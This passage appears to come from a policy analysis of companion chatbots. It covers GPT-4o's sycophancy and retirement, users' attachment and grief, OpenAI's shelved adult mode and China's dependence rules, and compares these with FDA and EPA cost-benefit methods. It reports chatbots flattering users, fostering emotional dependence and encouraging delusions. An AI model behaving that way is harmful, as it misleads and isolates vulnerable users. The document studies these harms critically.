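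Nobody can calculate GPT-4o's net effect from 300 delusions and an unknown number of prevented suicides. Both sets of stories come from people who had a reason to come forward, so neither shows how common such cases are. OpenAI also needed to know whether GPT-4o's successors could do the same good. If a newer model would have talked Estrella out of suicide just as well, his story is a reason to offer people a chatbot, but not to keep GPT-4o. If GPT-4o persuaded him because it was unusually warm, retiring it might lead to deaths. The same comparison applies to the harms, since some of the people who became delusional might have done so with any chatbot.

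OpenAI could not easily have removed the harm and kept the benefit, because both seem to have come from the model's tendency to mirror and encourage people. In October, Altman had told users that some people loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He promised then to keep it available to paying adults, at least for the time being.

### What public posts had already shown

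OpenAI could have learned about users' attachment well before the August backlash. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. In January 2023, 0.6% of posts expressed attachment to the chatbot or treated it as a companion. The share began to climb when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and peaked at 3.8% in April 2025. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy began to rise at the same time. It was 0.7% at the start of the period and 3.0% at the end.

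Dai and colleagues also tested whether someone watching at the time could have spotted this trend. Their software sorts posts into recurring topics and measures each day how strongly new posts match them. It raises an alert when a topic has grown by more than 5% over its earlier level and the growth is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm, so they used a test that keeps the overall chance of one at 10% or less, however long the monitoring lasts. The earliest alert for posts about emotional support and therapy came on October 29, 2024, almost six months before the sycophantic update and more than nine months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

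The researchers knew in 2026 which topic had mattered, but an observer in 2024 would have had to choose it in advance. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at around the same time, and probably few people would have found that worrying. The method also depended on how well the software had learned the topic. When it used topics learned from the first few months of posts, it never raised an alert about therapy. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general population.

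An alert of this kind would have given OpenAI reason to investigate, but rising emotional use could mean that ChatGPT was helping more people, making more people dependent, or both. About 20% of the posts about therapy also described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People who wrote about companionship were more than twice as likely as other posters to complain that the model had recently got worse, so a developer could have guessed that they would be upset if the model was replaced.

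In the week after GPT-5 came out, 1,332 posts expressed hatred of the new version, anger at the loss of GPT-4o or distress about missing conversations. At least 406 of them, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI's economists had estimated that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Posts and messages aren't directly comparable, and upset people post more, but the gap suggests that a developer can't judge how much a use matters to people from how often they use the model that way.

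OpenAI also had its own evidence. In August 2024, its system card for GPT-4o included a passage on emotional reliance. Outside testers of the more humanlike voice mode had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended, and that autumn the company began its study with MIT. A few days after the GPT-5 launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been closely tracking people's attachment for the past year or so. That is hard to reconcile with his remark at dinner that the company had not considered it, unless the researchers' findings never influenced the people who planned the launch.

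### The erotic "adult mode"

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. He wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and should treat adults like adults. He also said the company could relax some restrictions because it had mitigated the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT. Altman had also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

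OpenAI had introduced its council of wellbeing advisers hours before the announcement. It said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users, but its chief executive had already promised the feature. The announcement surprised and annoyed some of OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI had some relevant experience from its work with Replika, whose users often fell in love with their companions and exchanged sexual messages with them. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable,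 it was foreseen".

When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, all the members opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. On January 29, in its post about retiring GPT-4o, it said it was still making progress towards a version of ChatGPT for adults.

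Employees feared that erotic conversations with ChatGPT would lead to compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the displacement of real relationships. Nobody had tested this in a trial, so the employees and advisers were extrapolating from other cases. OpenAI also had no trial evidence that the feature was harmless or that people would benefit from it.

The evidence about age checks was more concrete. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software instead of asking everyone for identification, and at times the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so if that error rate held for all of them, 12 million would have been let through, though not all would have sought out erotic chats. OpenAI could have reduced that number by classing doubtful cases as minors, but that would have shut out more adults. The Next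 Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a slightly lower error rate of about 10%.

Engineers also struggled to build the feature. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Some investors asked why the company would endanger its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside".

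OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying that it wanted to work on other products first but that the mode was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan with no release date and said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also reports internal discussions about scrapping the project.

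The advisers' opposition was one of several pressures on OpenAI to stop. The company continued with its plan for weeks after their unanimous vote, and by the time it stopped, the age check was faulty, the model was hard to control, employees had doubts and investors were unenthusiastic. The Next Web thinks the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer products, and in the same week it announced that it would close Sora, its video app. Outsiders can't tell which pressure mattered most. If the mode had been easy to build and likely to make a lot of money, the advisers' opposition might not have been enough to stop it.

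### China's rules on emotional dependence

In China, the government acted first. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued rules in April 2026 that took effect on July 15. The rules ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that companies must warn users against relying too heavily on their services and may not design a service to replace social interaction. The rules also protect children and teenagers from content that could trigger extreme emotions or unhealthy habits.

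The government was trying to prevent harm before it became widespread. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, told the Associated Press that China has a tradition of paternalistic rules of this kind, and pointed to the suicides of young Americans who had used AI companions. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported in April on damage to users' mental health and relationships. But some Chinese users suspected that the government wanted young women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children.

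On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped the features that let users create companions with their own personalities, histories and voices. Qwen closed its feature immediately. Doubao gave users until October 15 to move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, also shut down a companion service. Doubao's users had created more than 8 million characters by May 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, but there is no recent count of the characters.

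The regulators prohibited inducing dependence, and the companies decided how to comply. ByteDance kept Maoxiang, which specialises in AI characters, so it evidently did not think it had to abandon them altogether. Moving them out of Doubao made it less likely that someone who wanted help with homework would end up with a virtual partner. But a company has little reason to look for the gentlest way to comply with a broad ban, because it could be penalised if a companion made someone dependent but not for taking away one that did someone good.

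Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate student, had spent two years talking to an AI version of the video game character Scaramouche, at one point for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt and taught her that she was a worthy person. She understood why the company had to obey the rules, but thought the abrupt shutdown showed no regard for users' feelings. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, was less attached to AI, but had relied on it when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there.

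A woman named Chen had modelled her companion on a former boyfriend, using his habits of speech and recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. It let her say things she had held back, but the chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past. She came to value the companion, which was attentive and always available, above her real memories of the man. When Doubao closed the feature, she was overcome with grief. She moved her data to Maoxiang, paid another platform for a new version of him and joined a group campaigning for users' rights. None of the replacements felt the same, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

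Chen's case would be difficult under either approach to dependence described earlier. She could see that the companion had held her back, so by Anthropic's test she might not, on reflection, endorse her reliance on it. Yet she still wanted the companion after the shutdown had given her time to reflect. A regulator could reasonably count her among the people the ban was meant to protect, but the ban shifted her dependence to another company's product, at her own expense, and left her in a worse state.

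### Why withdrawal does harm

Chen's grief was not unusual. Boles describes a 2026 study in which De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. The first was Replika's abrupt removal of erotic role-play from its companions in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The second was OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users on both forums said their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

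Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that people who described the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for its return. The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, and only a beloved pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the others, which suggests that their answers reflected more than annoyance at losing a good product.

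These figures describe posts, and the people who write on such forums are probably heavier users than average. A rise from 13% to 38% doesn't mean a quarter of Replika's users were hurt, since satisfied users may have posted nothing. No one assessed the writers clinically. But the study shows that a developer can cause distress by removing a feature, even a harmful one that it had good reason to remove.

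Some of the anger over the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025 was about users having no say. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of protest posts. People who wrote that OpenAI had forced the change on them were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but no more likely to express grief. The sample was small, but if the pattern holds, longer notice and a choice of models would reduce users' sense of injustice but might leave much of the grief.

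Developers could still make endings less painful. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, suggests that platforms let users save their memories, move their characters and mourn them. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed how its companions should end. They expect more such endings as governments require companies to protect vulnerable users.

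A developer can also close a product to new users while letting people who already depend on it keep using it for a time. OpenAI did not do this with GPT-4o. After August 2025 any paying subscriber could choose the model, so new people could become attached to it until shortly before it was removed. Closing it to new users would have capped the number who eventually lost it. But this approach leaves existing users exposed to any harm the model does, and those in the middle of a delusion may need to stop using it more than anyone else.

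People may grieve when a developer withdraws a companion product, whether it comforted or isolated them, so their grief is not evidence that the product was good for them. A developer that sells subscriptions has a motive to treat that grief as proof of value. But the pain is a real harm, and a developer creates the conditions for it by launching a product widely before understanding its effects.

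The invented warm chatbot shows how this affects the first release. Suppose the developer launches it and learns a year later that the lower estimate of the average gain was right. Users gain 200,000 points of life satisfaction a year, but the 150,000 who become dependent lose 300,000, so the chatbot does 100,000 points of net harm a year. If withdrawing it would lower each dependent user's life satisfaction by one further point for a year, withdrawal would do 150,000 points of harm. A developer that looked only one year ahead would therefore keep a product it should never have launched, even though withdrawal would be better over two years.

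The pain of a possible withdrawal also raises the confidence the developer needs at the start. With the higher average gain, the chatbot does 700,000 points of net good in its first year. If withdrawal were painless, launching to everyone would do more good than harm on average as long as the higher figure had at least a 13% chance of being right. Including the pain of withdrawal raises that minimum to 26%, which is still not demanding because the potential gain in this example is large. With a smaller potential gain or deeper grief, the developer would need to be much more confident.

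The developer could instead start by offering the chatbot to 1 million people. Only about 1,500 of them would become dependent, and withdrawing it would lose about 1,500 points. If everyone answered a survey, comparing these people with another million who did not have the chatbot would give the developer roughly an 80% chance of telling the two average gains apart. Everyone outside the trial would miss any benefit for a year. The developer could also tell participants at the start when the trial would end, though some would become attached anyway.

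OpenAI stopped adult mode before anyone had used it. Adults who wanted the feature went without it, and the company had spent months on it, but no user lost a companion they had become attached to.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Benefit claimed | Harm feared | Evidence at the time | Who decided | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A more capable model that users preferred | Flattery and over-eager conversation | Good A/B results; testers' unease; no sycophancy test | OpenAI, against the tone team's advice | Reversal within days, to a version that also flattered users |
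| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025, and retirement, February 2026 | Safer, better replacements | Loss of support; grief | Rising attachment in public posts; later, lawsuits, users' testimony and 0.1% daily use | OpenAI | Return for paying users within days; final retirement after 15 days' notice |
| Adult mode, October 2025 to March 2026 | Freedom for adults; growth | Dependence; access by minors | About 12% of minors passed as adults; no trial of the effects | OpenAI, under pressure from advisers, staff and investors | Shelved with no release date |
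| Chinese companion features, July 2026 | Protection from dependence | Loss of comfort; grief | Suicides in the United States; reports of harm in China | Regulators set the rules; companies chose how to comply | Doubao and Qwen dropped the features; some users sought replacements |

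## How do public health regulators count pleasure, addiction and effects they cannot price?

Nobody in these four cases published an estimate of what users would gain and lose. US regulators often have to publish one, even when the gain is pleasure, the users may be addicted and the evidence is poor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once cut its estimate of a tobacco rule's health benefits by 70% to allow for the pleasure smokers would lose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 2026 to stop putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. Critics accused both agencies of badly miscalculating.

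### Counting people who don't use the product

A 2009 law requires a company to get the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, meaning one that came on the market after February 15, 2007. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explains that the FDA must consider the risks and benefits for the whole population, including people who don't use the product. The agency must therefore consider how many current users will give up tobacco because of the product, and how many other people will start.

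Suppose a new e-cigarette attracts 100,000 people. Of them, 30,000 are smokers who give up cigarettes and would otherwise have kept smoking. Another 20,000 are smokers who would have switched to a different e-cigarette anyway. The other 50,000, mostly young, would otherwise never have used nicotine. If each of the 30,000 gains two years of healthy life and each new user loses six months, the product adds 60,000 years and takes away 25,000. If each new user loses 18 months, it takes away 75,000 and does more harm than good. The 20,000 who would have switched anyway don't change the totals, although the company could truthfully say that they gave up smoking with its product.

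An A/B test of a chatbot covers only people who use it. A population test for the warm chatbot would also include the widower's friends, who see less of him. It would separate people who were already looking for an artificial companion from those who came for other help, such as with spreadsheets, and ended up with a companion.

On May 5, 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised four e-cigarette products from the company Glas. Two of them, in mango and blueberry, were the first it had allowed in a flavour other than tobacco or menthol, according to Filter's *FDA Finally Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes. Here's What It Took* (2026). HealthDay reports that the agency had previously rejected more than a million fruit-, candy- and dessert-flavoured products. The FDA held that such flavours appeal to children, so a flavoured product had to offer adults an extra benefit to make up for that risk.

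The FDA had looked for the extra benefit of flavours by comparing flavoured products with tobacco-flavoured ones. If a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette would help the same smokers quit, a mango-flavoured one has no additional health benefit, and any teenager it attracts is a net loss. By the same reasoning, developers should count as a benefit of a warmer chatbot only the comfort it provides beyond what the current version already does.

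*FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an FDA memo on a three-month study by the e-cigarette company Glas. Smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than the tobacco flavour. In earlier applications, menthol products from Juul and NJOY had done better than tobacco flavours. The FDA decided that Glas "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit" because users have to unlock each device, which made young people unlikely to use it.

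That reasoning is sound if the lock keeps out nearly all teenagers, because the flavours then need little extra benefit to outweigh the harm. The study also doesn't prove that the flavours are useless to adults. It could have missed a modest difference, and because its participants had already agreed to try a product, it can't show whether mango would persuade more smokers to do so. But the decision now depends heavily on the lock, which can't stop an older friend from unlocking a device and handing it over. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Cancer Advocates Urge Lawmakers to Reduce the Toll of Tobacco* objected that the FDA was taking this risk just after youth vaping had fallen from 5.9% in 2024 to 5.2% in 2025.

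The FDA can check such predictions after a launch. According to an FDA bulletin, it can require a company to measure how well its protections for young people work and report who sees its advertising, and can suspend or withdraw permission if the product no longer passes the test. A chatbot developer could attach similar conditions to its own releases.

The test is still law, but its application changed considerably during 2026. President Trump rebuked the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, for approving flavoured products too slowly, and Makary reportedly opposed the Glas products after the agency's scientists had cleared them (Pharmacy Times, 2026). Later in May, the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that new FDA guidelines could let more unauthorised products onto the market. Senior officials in the agency's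 tobacco centre had not known the guidelines were coming.

In August a federal appeals court overturned FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The court found that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard amounting to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, 2026). According to FDA Law Blog, the FDA must invite public comment before it adopts a general product standard, but it had maintained that it was only judging products case by case. The same month, the agency authorised a new Juul device that checks users' ages (CBS News, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*, 2026).

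### The 70% deduction for lost pleasure

The FDA looks mainly at health when it decides on a single product, but executive orders also require it to assess all the costs and benefits of a general rule, so it has to decide whether to count smokers' enjoyment. Economists measure enjoyment by consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A smoker who would pay up to $12 for an $8 pack of cigarettes gets a surplus of $4.

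*Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) traces how the FDA's treatment of smokers' lost enjoyment changed. In 1995 the agency left it out of an analysis of restrictions on sales to minors, because adults could still smoke as much as they liked. In 2010, when it proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packs, it halved the estimated health benefits to smokers to allow for lost enjoyment. Health charities called the deduction improper, and an economist working for the tobacco industry called it arbitrary. In the final rule, the FDA used deductions from 10% to 93%.

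The 70% figure comes from the FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products to be Subject to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic* (2014), which proposed extending the agency's authority to e-cigarettes, cigars and other products. The agency began with an estimate by the economists Gruber and Köszegi that each pack of cigarettes costs the smoker $30.45 in lost life. Gruber had also estimated that a tax of $5 to $10 a pack would reduce smoking to the level people would choose without lapses of self-control or similar mistakes.

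The FDA treated this tax as the part of the harm that smokers overlook when they buy a pack. If they overlook $5 to $10 of a $30 harm, they must be taking the other $20 to $25 into account and still finding the pack worth buying. By giving it up, they would therefore gain $30 worth of health and lose $20 to $25 worth of pleasure, a net gain of 16% to 33% of the health gain. The FDA used 30% in its main calculation, so it deducted 70% of the health gain for lost pleasure.

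Other agencies had counted lost pleasure before. The EPA, for instance, accounted for people eating fewer apples if pesticide limits raised the price. But former officials said such adjustments were relatively small, according to Lincoln Daily News.

Nine economists challenged the method in *An Evaluation of FDA’s Analysis of the Costs and Benefits* (Chaloupka, Warner and colleagues, 2014). They concluded that the FDA had substantially underestimated the net benefits of the graphic warnings, and said that most of their criticisms applied to other tobacco rules too. *Top Economists Tell FDA Its Cost-Benefit Analyses of Tobacco Rules are Badly* (Myers, 2014) summarises their argument. Consumer surplus measures welfare when buyers are informed and rational, but most smokers become addicted as children, before they understand how hard it will be to stop. Most later regret having started, and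 many smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal. The economists concluded that the FDA should leave out nearly all of the supposed lost pleasure. Gruber, one of the nine, called the FDA's approach "a misapplication of my work".

Myers, who led an anti-smoking group, added that the FDA's method makes a policy seem more costly the better it works. This isn't a flaw in itself, because even with a 70% deduction, ten people who quit add ten times as much net benefit as one. The important question is whether 70% is the right deduction.

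Smokers' regret is good evidence that regulators put too high a value on the pleasure lost by quitting. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, based on a 2014 national survey, found high levels of regret and concluded that smokers get little benefit from continuing. But a person can wish they had never started and still find it miserable to stop. That misery counts against quitting, although it mostly fades while the gain in health lasts.

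Some economists argued for a large deduction. Elizabeth Ashley and two other government economists thought that lost enjoyment cancelled at least two-thirds of the health gains. W. Kip Viscusi, whom tobacco companies paid for his comment to the FDA, argued that people know the risks of smoking and may even overestimate them. *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, goes further and argues that only the adult using a product can judge what they gain from it, so the FDA should count the whole surplus that smokers and vapers reveal by buying. This is partly a claim about who has the right to decide, so better data on addiction would not refute it, but it is much less persuasive for someone who became addicted at 15.

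Levy and colleagues think both camps should instead start by asking what a fully informed and rational person would choose, then measure how much worse off people are because they choose differently. By this measure, a rule that makes smokers smoke less can't benefit them if they already choose well, however much longer they live, but it may benefit them a great deal if they choose badly. This approach shows why the camps disagree, but using it still requires finding out what smokers would choose without addiction.

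HHS, the federal health department that includes the FDA, has published one way to separate the enjoyment of smoking from the effects of addiction. It uses smokers who don't meet the criteria for nicotine dependence as the standard, on the grounds that addiction is less likely to have increased how much they smoke. Regulators can then use the value these people place on cigarettes to estimate how much other smokers really enjoy them. An alternative standard is smokers aged 30 to 45 with college degrees. Both are imperfect, because people who never become dependent may enjoy smoking less.

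The FDA dropped the 70% deduction when it issued the final rule in May 2016. It said the figure probably overstated the losses of people who continued to use the products, and that people who never start have very little to lose. It expected the right figure to be much lower but could not estimate it reliably, so it did not adopt another, including the zero that critics wanted.

### Does continued use of a companion show benefit?

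Chen, who lost the companion modelled on her former boyfriend, said she would gladly pay to have it back. An analyst who took consumer surplus at face value would count everything she was willing to pay as a benefit. By Chaloupka and colleagues' argument, part of that amount may be what she would pay to end her distress. Both could be true, because she valued the companion's attentive company but would have been less distressed afterwards if she had never used it.

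If a developer measures benefit by the dollar value users place on its product, dependence makes the product look more beneficial. Suppose 950,000 of a chatbot's million users would each want $10 to go without it for a month, and the other 50,000, who are dependent on it, would each want $100. The total is $14.5 million, and about a third of it comes from the 5% who are dependent. If the developer then makes the chatbot more compelling and another 50,000 people become dependent, the total rises to $19 million, even if nobody is happier. Hours of use and return visits have the same defect as measures of benefit, because dependence raises them too.

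A developer could adapt HHS's method by finding users who can easily go a week without the chatbot and measuring how long they choose to talk to it. If users who resemble the widower but aren't dependent talk for 40 minutes an evening, the developer could reasonably count the first 40 minutes of his two hours as a benefit and be more doubtful about the rest. But he may talk for longer because he is lonelier and needs more company. The developer could reduce this problem by comparing people who were equally lonely when they started using the chatbot, if it had asked them then how lonely they were.

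The FDA's distinction between people who continue and people who never start also matters for release decisions, because withdrawing a chatbot causes grief that would not occur if it had never launched. If a developer asks attached users how much they would miss the product, their answers measure the harm of withdrawing it. The developer would be wrong to use those answers as the value of launching a similar product to new people.

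The case against counting pleasure is weaker for AI companions than for cigarettes. Smoking causes large and well-established harm, and most smokers started as children. Many companion users started as adults, and researchers have not established that companions harm the average user. Calling their enjoyment a symptom of addiction would assume what the developer needs to find out. Still, the tobacco dispute suggests a useful survey question: whether users wish they had never started. Their answers would reveal more about dependence than asking whether they enjoyed their last conversation.

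### How large would the effect have to be?

After abandoning the 70% figure, the FDA relied on break-even analysis, which the White House budget office recommends to agencies when they can't put a figure on an important benefit or cost. Analysts add up the effects they can price, work out what the missing effect would have to be worth for the rule to break even, and then judge whether the effect is likely to be that large.

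The FDA had already done one such calculation in the 2014 proposal. It estimated the rule's costs at $592 million over 20 years and valued a year of life at $335,327. After the 70% deduction, each year saved counted for about $100,600, so the rule's benefits would exceed its costs if it saved more than 5,885 years of life. Without the deduction, it would have needed to save only about 1,765.

By 2016 the estimated cost had risen to $988.2 million, and the FDA valued a year in full health at $472,000. It recalculated the break-even point with several deductions for lost pleasure. About 34.9 million people used the products, so it is possible to convert each total into healthy time per user:

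| Deduction for lost pleasure | Years of full health needed | Healthy time needed per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,094 | About 32 minutes |
| 20% | 2,617 | About 39 minutes |
| 50% | 4,187 | About 63 minutes |
| 70% | 6,979 | About 1 hour 45 minutes |

Any deduction between zero and 70% made little difference to this decision, though economists had argued for years about the right one. Someone who expected the rule to give users an average of two more healthy hours over their lives should have supported it under every assumption in the table, and someone who expected five minutes should have opposed it. A developer could use break-even analysis in the same way to find out which disagreements among its staff affect a release decision.

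A rule with a low break-even point may still fail to reach it. The FDA admitted that its rule might make health worse, because the cost of applying for permission could drive e-cigarettes off the market. One commenter predicted that more than 99% of e-cigarette products would disappear. If e-cigarettes were safer than cigarettes and enough smokers depended on them as a substitute, some people would then go back to smoking. When an effect could be either good or bad, comparing the break-even point with the most hopeful estimate is misleading.

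The unit also affects how demanding a break-even result sounds. The FDA's 2020 rule on graphic cigarette warnings, *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements*, puts its cost at $107 million to $114 million a year. It gives no figure for the benefits, so the agency used a break-even approach, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The rule would break even if the information on each pack were worth about one cent, which implies sales of roughly 11 billion packs a year.

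Hardly anyone would dispute a benefit of one cent, though many might ask for evidence of benefits worth $107 million, even though the two requirements are the same. The FDA also made the requirement easier to meet by defining the benefit as better public understanding of the risks, even if no one smoked less. A court had blocked its earlier warnings in 2012 because the agency had not shown that they would reduce smoking. A product manager could do something similar by asking whether a warm chatbot is worth a cent per conversation. The method is a better check if people agree beforehand on the unit, what counts as a benefit and what evidence would show that the product has broken even.

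### Leaving an effect out

In an economic analysis of new pollution limits for gas-burning turbines, which are common in power plants, the EPA wrote on January 12, 2026 that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) links long-term exposure to ozone or PM2.5, which is fine particle pollution, to asthma, heart and lung disease and early death. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the change will apply to everything the EPA's air office proposes, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

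The EPA's main reason for not pricing these effects was uncertainty. It said that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, and that the effects had become harder to estimate as emissions fell. According to Newsday, it promised to keep reporting quantities of emissions and to resume pricing their effects once it was confident enough in its models. Business groups also complained that the government gave too much weight to reductions in fine particles when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

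These criticisms of a single confident figure are reasonable, but removing the figure creates a worse error. Suppose a pollution limit costs industry $20 million a year, and scientists think the health benefits are worth between $10 million and $200 million. An analyst who reported the benefits as exactly $105 million would be claiming too much, while one who reported the whole range would show that the limit could lose $10 million or gain $180 million. An analyst who left the benefits out would be counting them as zero, which nobody believes is correct, and would report a loss of $20 million, which is worse than the worst result in the range.

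The EPA estimated the turbine rule's cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch, but put no dollar value on its health effects, although both are uncertain. The agency did not claim that clean air is worthless, and officials can still consider tonnes of pollution, but they have no way to compare tonnes with dollars.

Resources for the Future, an economic research institute, defends the EPA's earlier methods in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, noting that they had been peer reviewed and used for decades. It also objects to counting only the regulated industry's costs. Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg Law (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*) that the earlier figures had helped the public understand the value of the agency's work. The Environmental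 Defense Fund says in *Trump EPA Finalizes Weak Rule to Reduce Dangerous Air Pollution* (2026) that the final limits are much less protective than those the Biden administration had proposed, and for some plants weaker than the limits in force since 2006.

The EPA could have used break-even analysis, as the FDA did when it couldn't price the benefits of its warnings. If preventing one early death is worth $10 million, a round number close to what US agencies use, a pollution rule that costs $22.6 million a year breaks even when it prevents two or three deaths a year. Experts could then have argued about whether a given limit would prevent that many deaths, without claiming to know the exact number.

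Chatbot developers can leave out harms or benefits through their choice of measure. A team that judges a warm chatbot by its ratings in an A/B test gives dependence a value of zero, while one that uses the emotional reliance score in a system card gives comfort a value of zero. Either team can do this without deciding that the effect it omits is unimportant. The tobacco economists who wanted to exclude lost pleasure also set an effect close to zero, but they argued openly that zero was roughly the right value.

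### Why chatbots are harder to regulate this way

Chatbots change much faster than cigarettes. The FDA took two years to turn its 2014 proposal into a final rule, and cigars changed little in that time. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that a one-year study of the original version would have described a product that no longer existed. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a feature that many versions share, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. But they would still have to assume that warmth has similar effects in a more capable model with a better memory.

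A US tobacco company may not sell a new product unless it can show that the product is good for public health. No US agency has to approve a chatbot's personality, so a developer can release one without showing any benefit, and critics then have to show that it does harm. When evidence is scarce, whoever has to provide it will often lose, so a lack of evidence keeps an e-cigarette off the market but not a companion chatbot. A developer could choose to require proof of benefit before a release, but its competitors could still launch without it.

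Licensing also has drawbacks. Smokers who would have switched to a rejected e-cigarette may go on smoking, and a regulator that had to approve every change in a chatbot's tone would delay improvements as well as mistakes. Licensing also works only if the regulator enforces it, and the FDA's May 2026 guidelines raise doubts about whether the FDA will.

AI developers also have far less data on outcomes than the FDA has on smoking. When the FDA valued the benefits of quitting, it could cite research showing that a typical 24-year-old woman who smokes loses 2.4 years of life and a typical man of that age loses 4.4. Even so, it could not predict how many people would respond to a new warning on a cigar box. The best trial comparing warm and cold chatbots lasted only a month, so researchers can't yet say whether years of use would leave a typical person better or worse off. A developer can still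 calculate how large the effect would have to be to change its decision, but it has much less evidence for judging whether the effect is that large.

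## What would a drug regulator's method say about a companion chatbot?

Drug regulators often have to decide with incomplete evidence. When the US approves a new drug, officials may not know how often rare serious side effects occur or whether the drug still works after years of use, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The developer of a warm chatbot similarly doesn't know how many users will become seriously dependent or whether the comfort will last.

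The law requires a drug to be safe and effective. Every drug can harm someone, so the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. Reviewers record their reasoning in a standard table, the Benefit-Risk Framework. A developer could fill in the same table for a chatbot.

### The FDA's framework, row by row

The table has four rows, followed by an overall conclusion. In each row, the reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusion and reasons in the other. A reader can therefore accept the evidence in a row and still dispute the conclusion drawn from it.

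In the top row, reviewers describe who has the condition, how severe it is and which parts of it matter most to patients. For a companion chatbot, the condition would be loneliness. Some users are severely isolated, but others only want help with a spreadsheet and have no condition to treat. The FDA tolerates less risk from products for healthy people, such as preventive medicines, so the presence of these other users would count against a chatbot that was warm by default.

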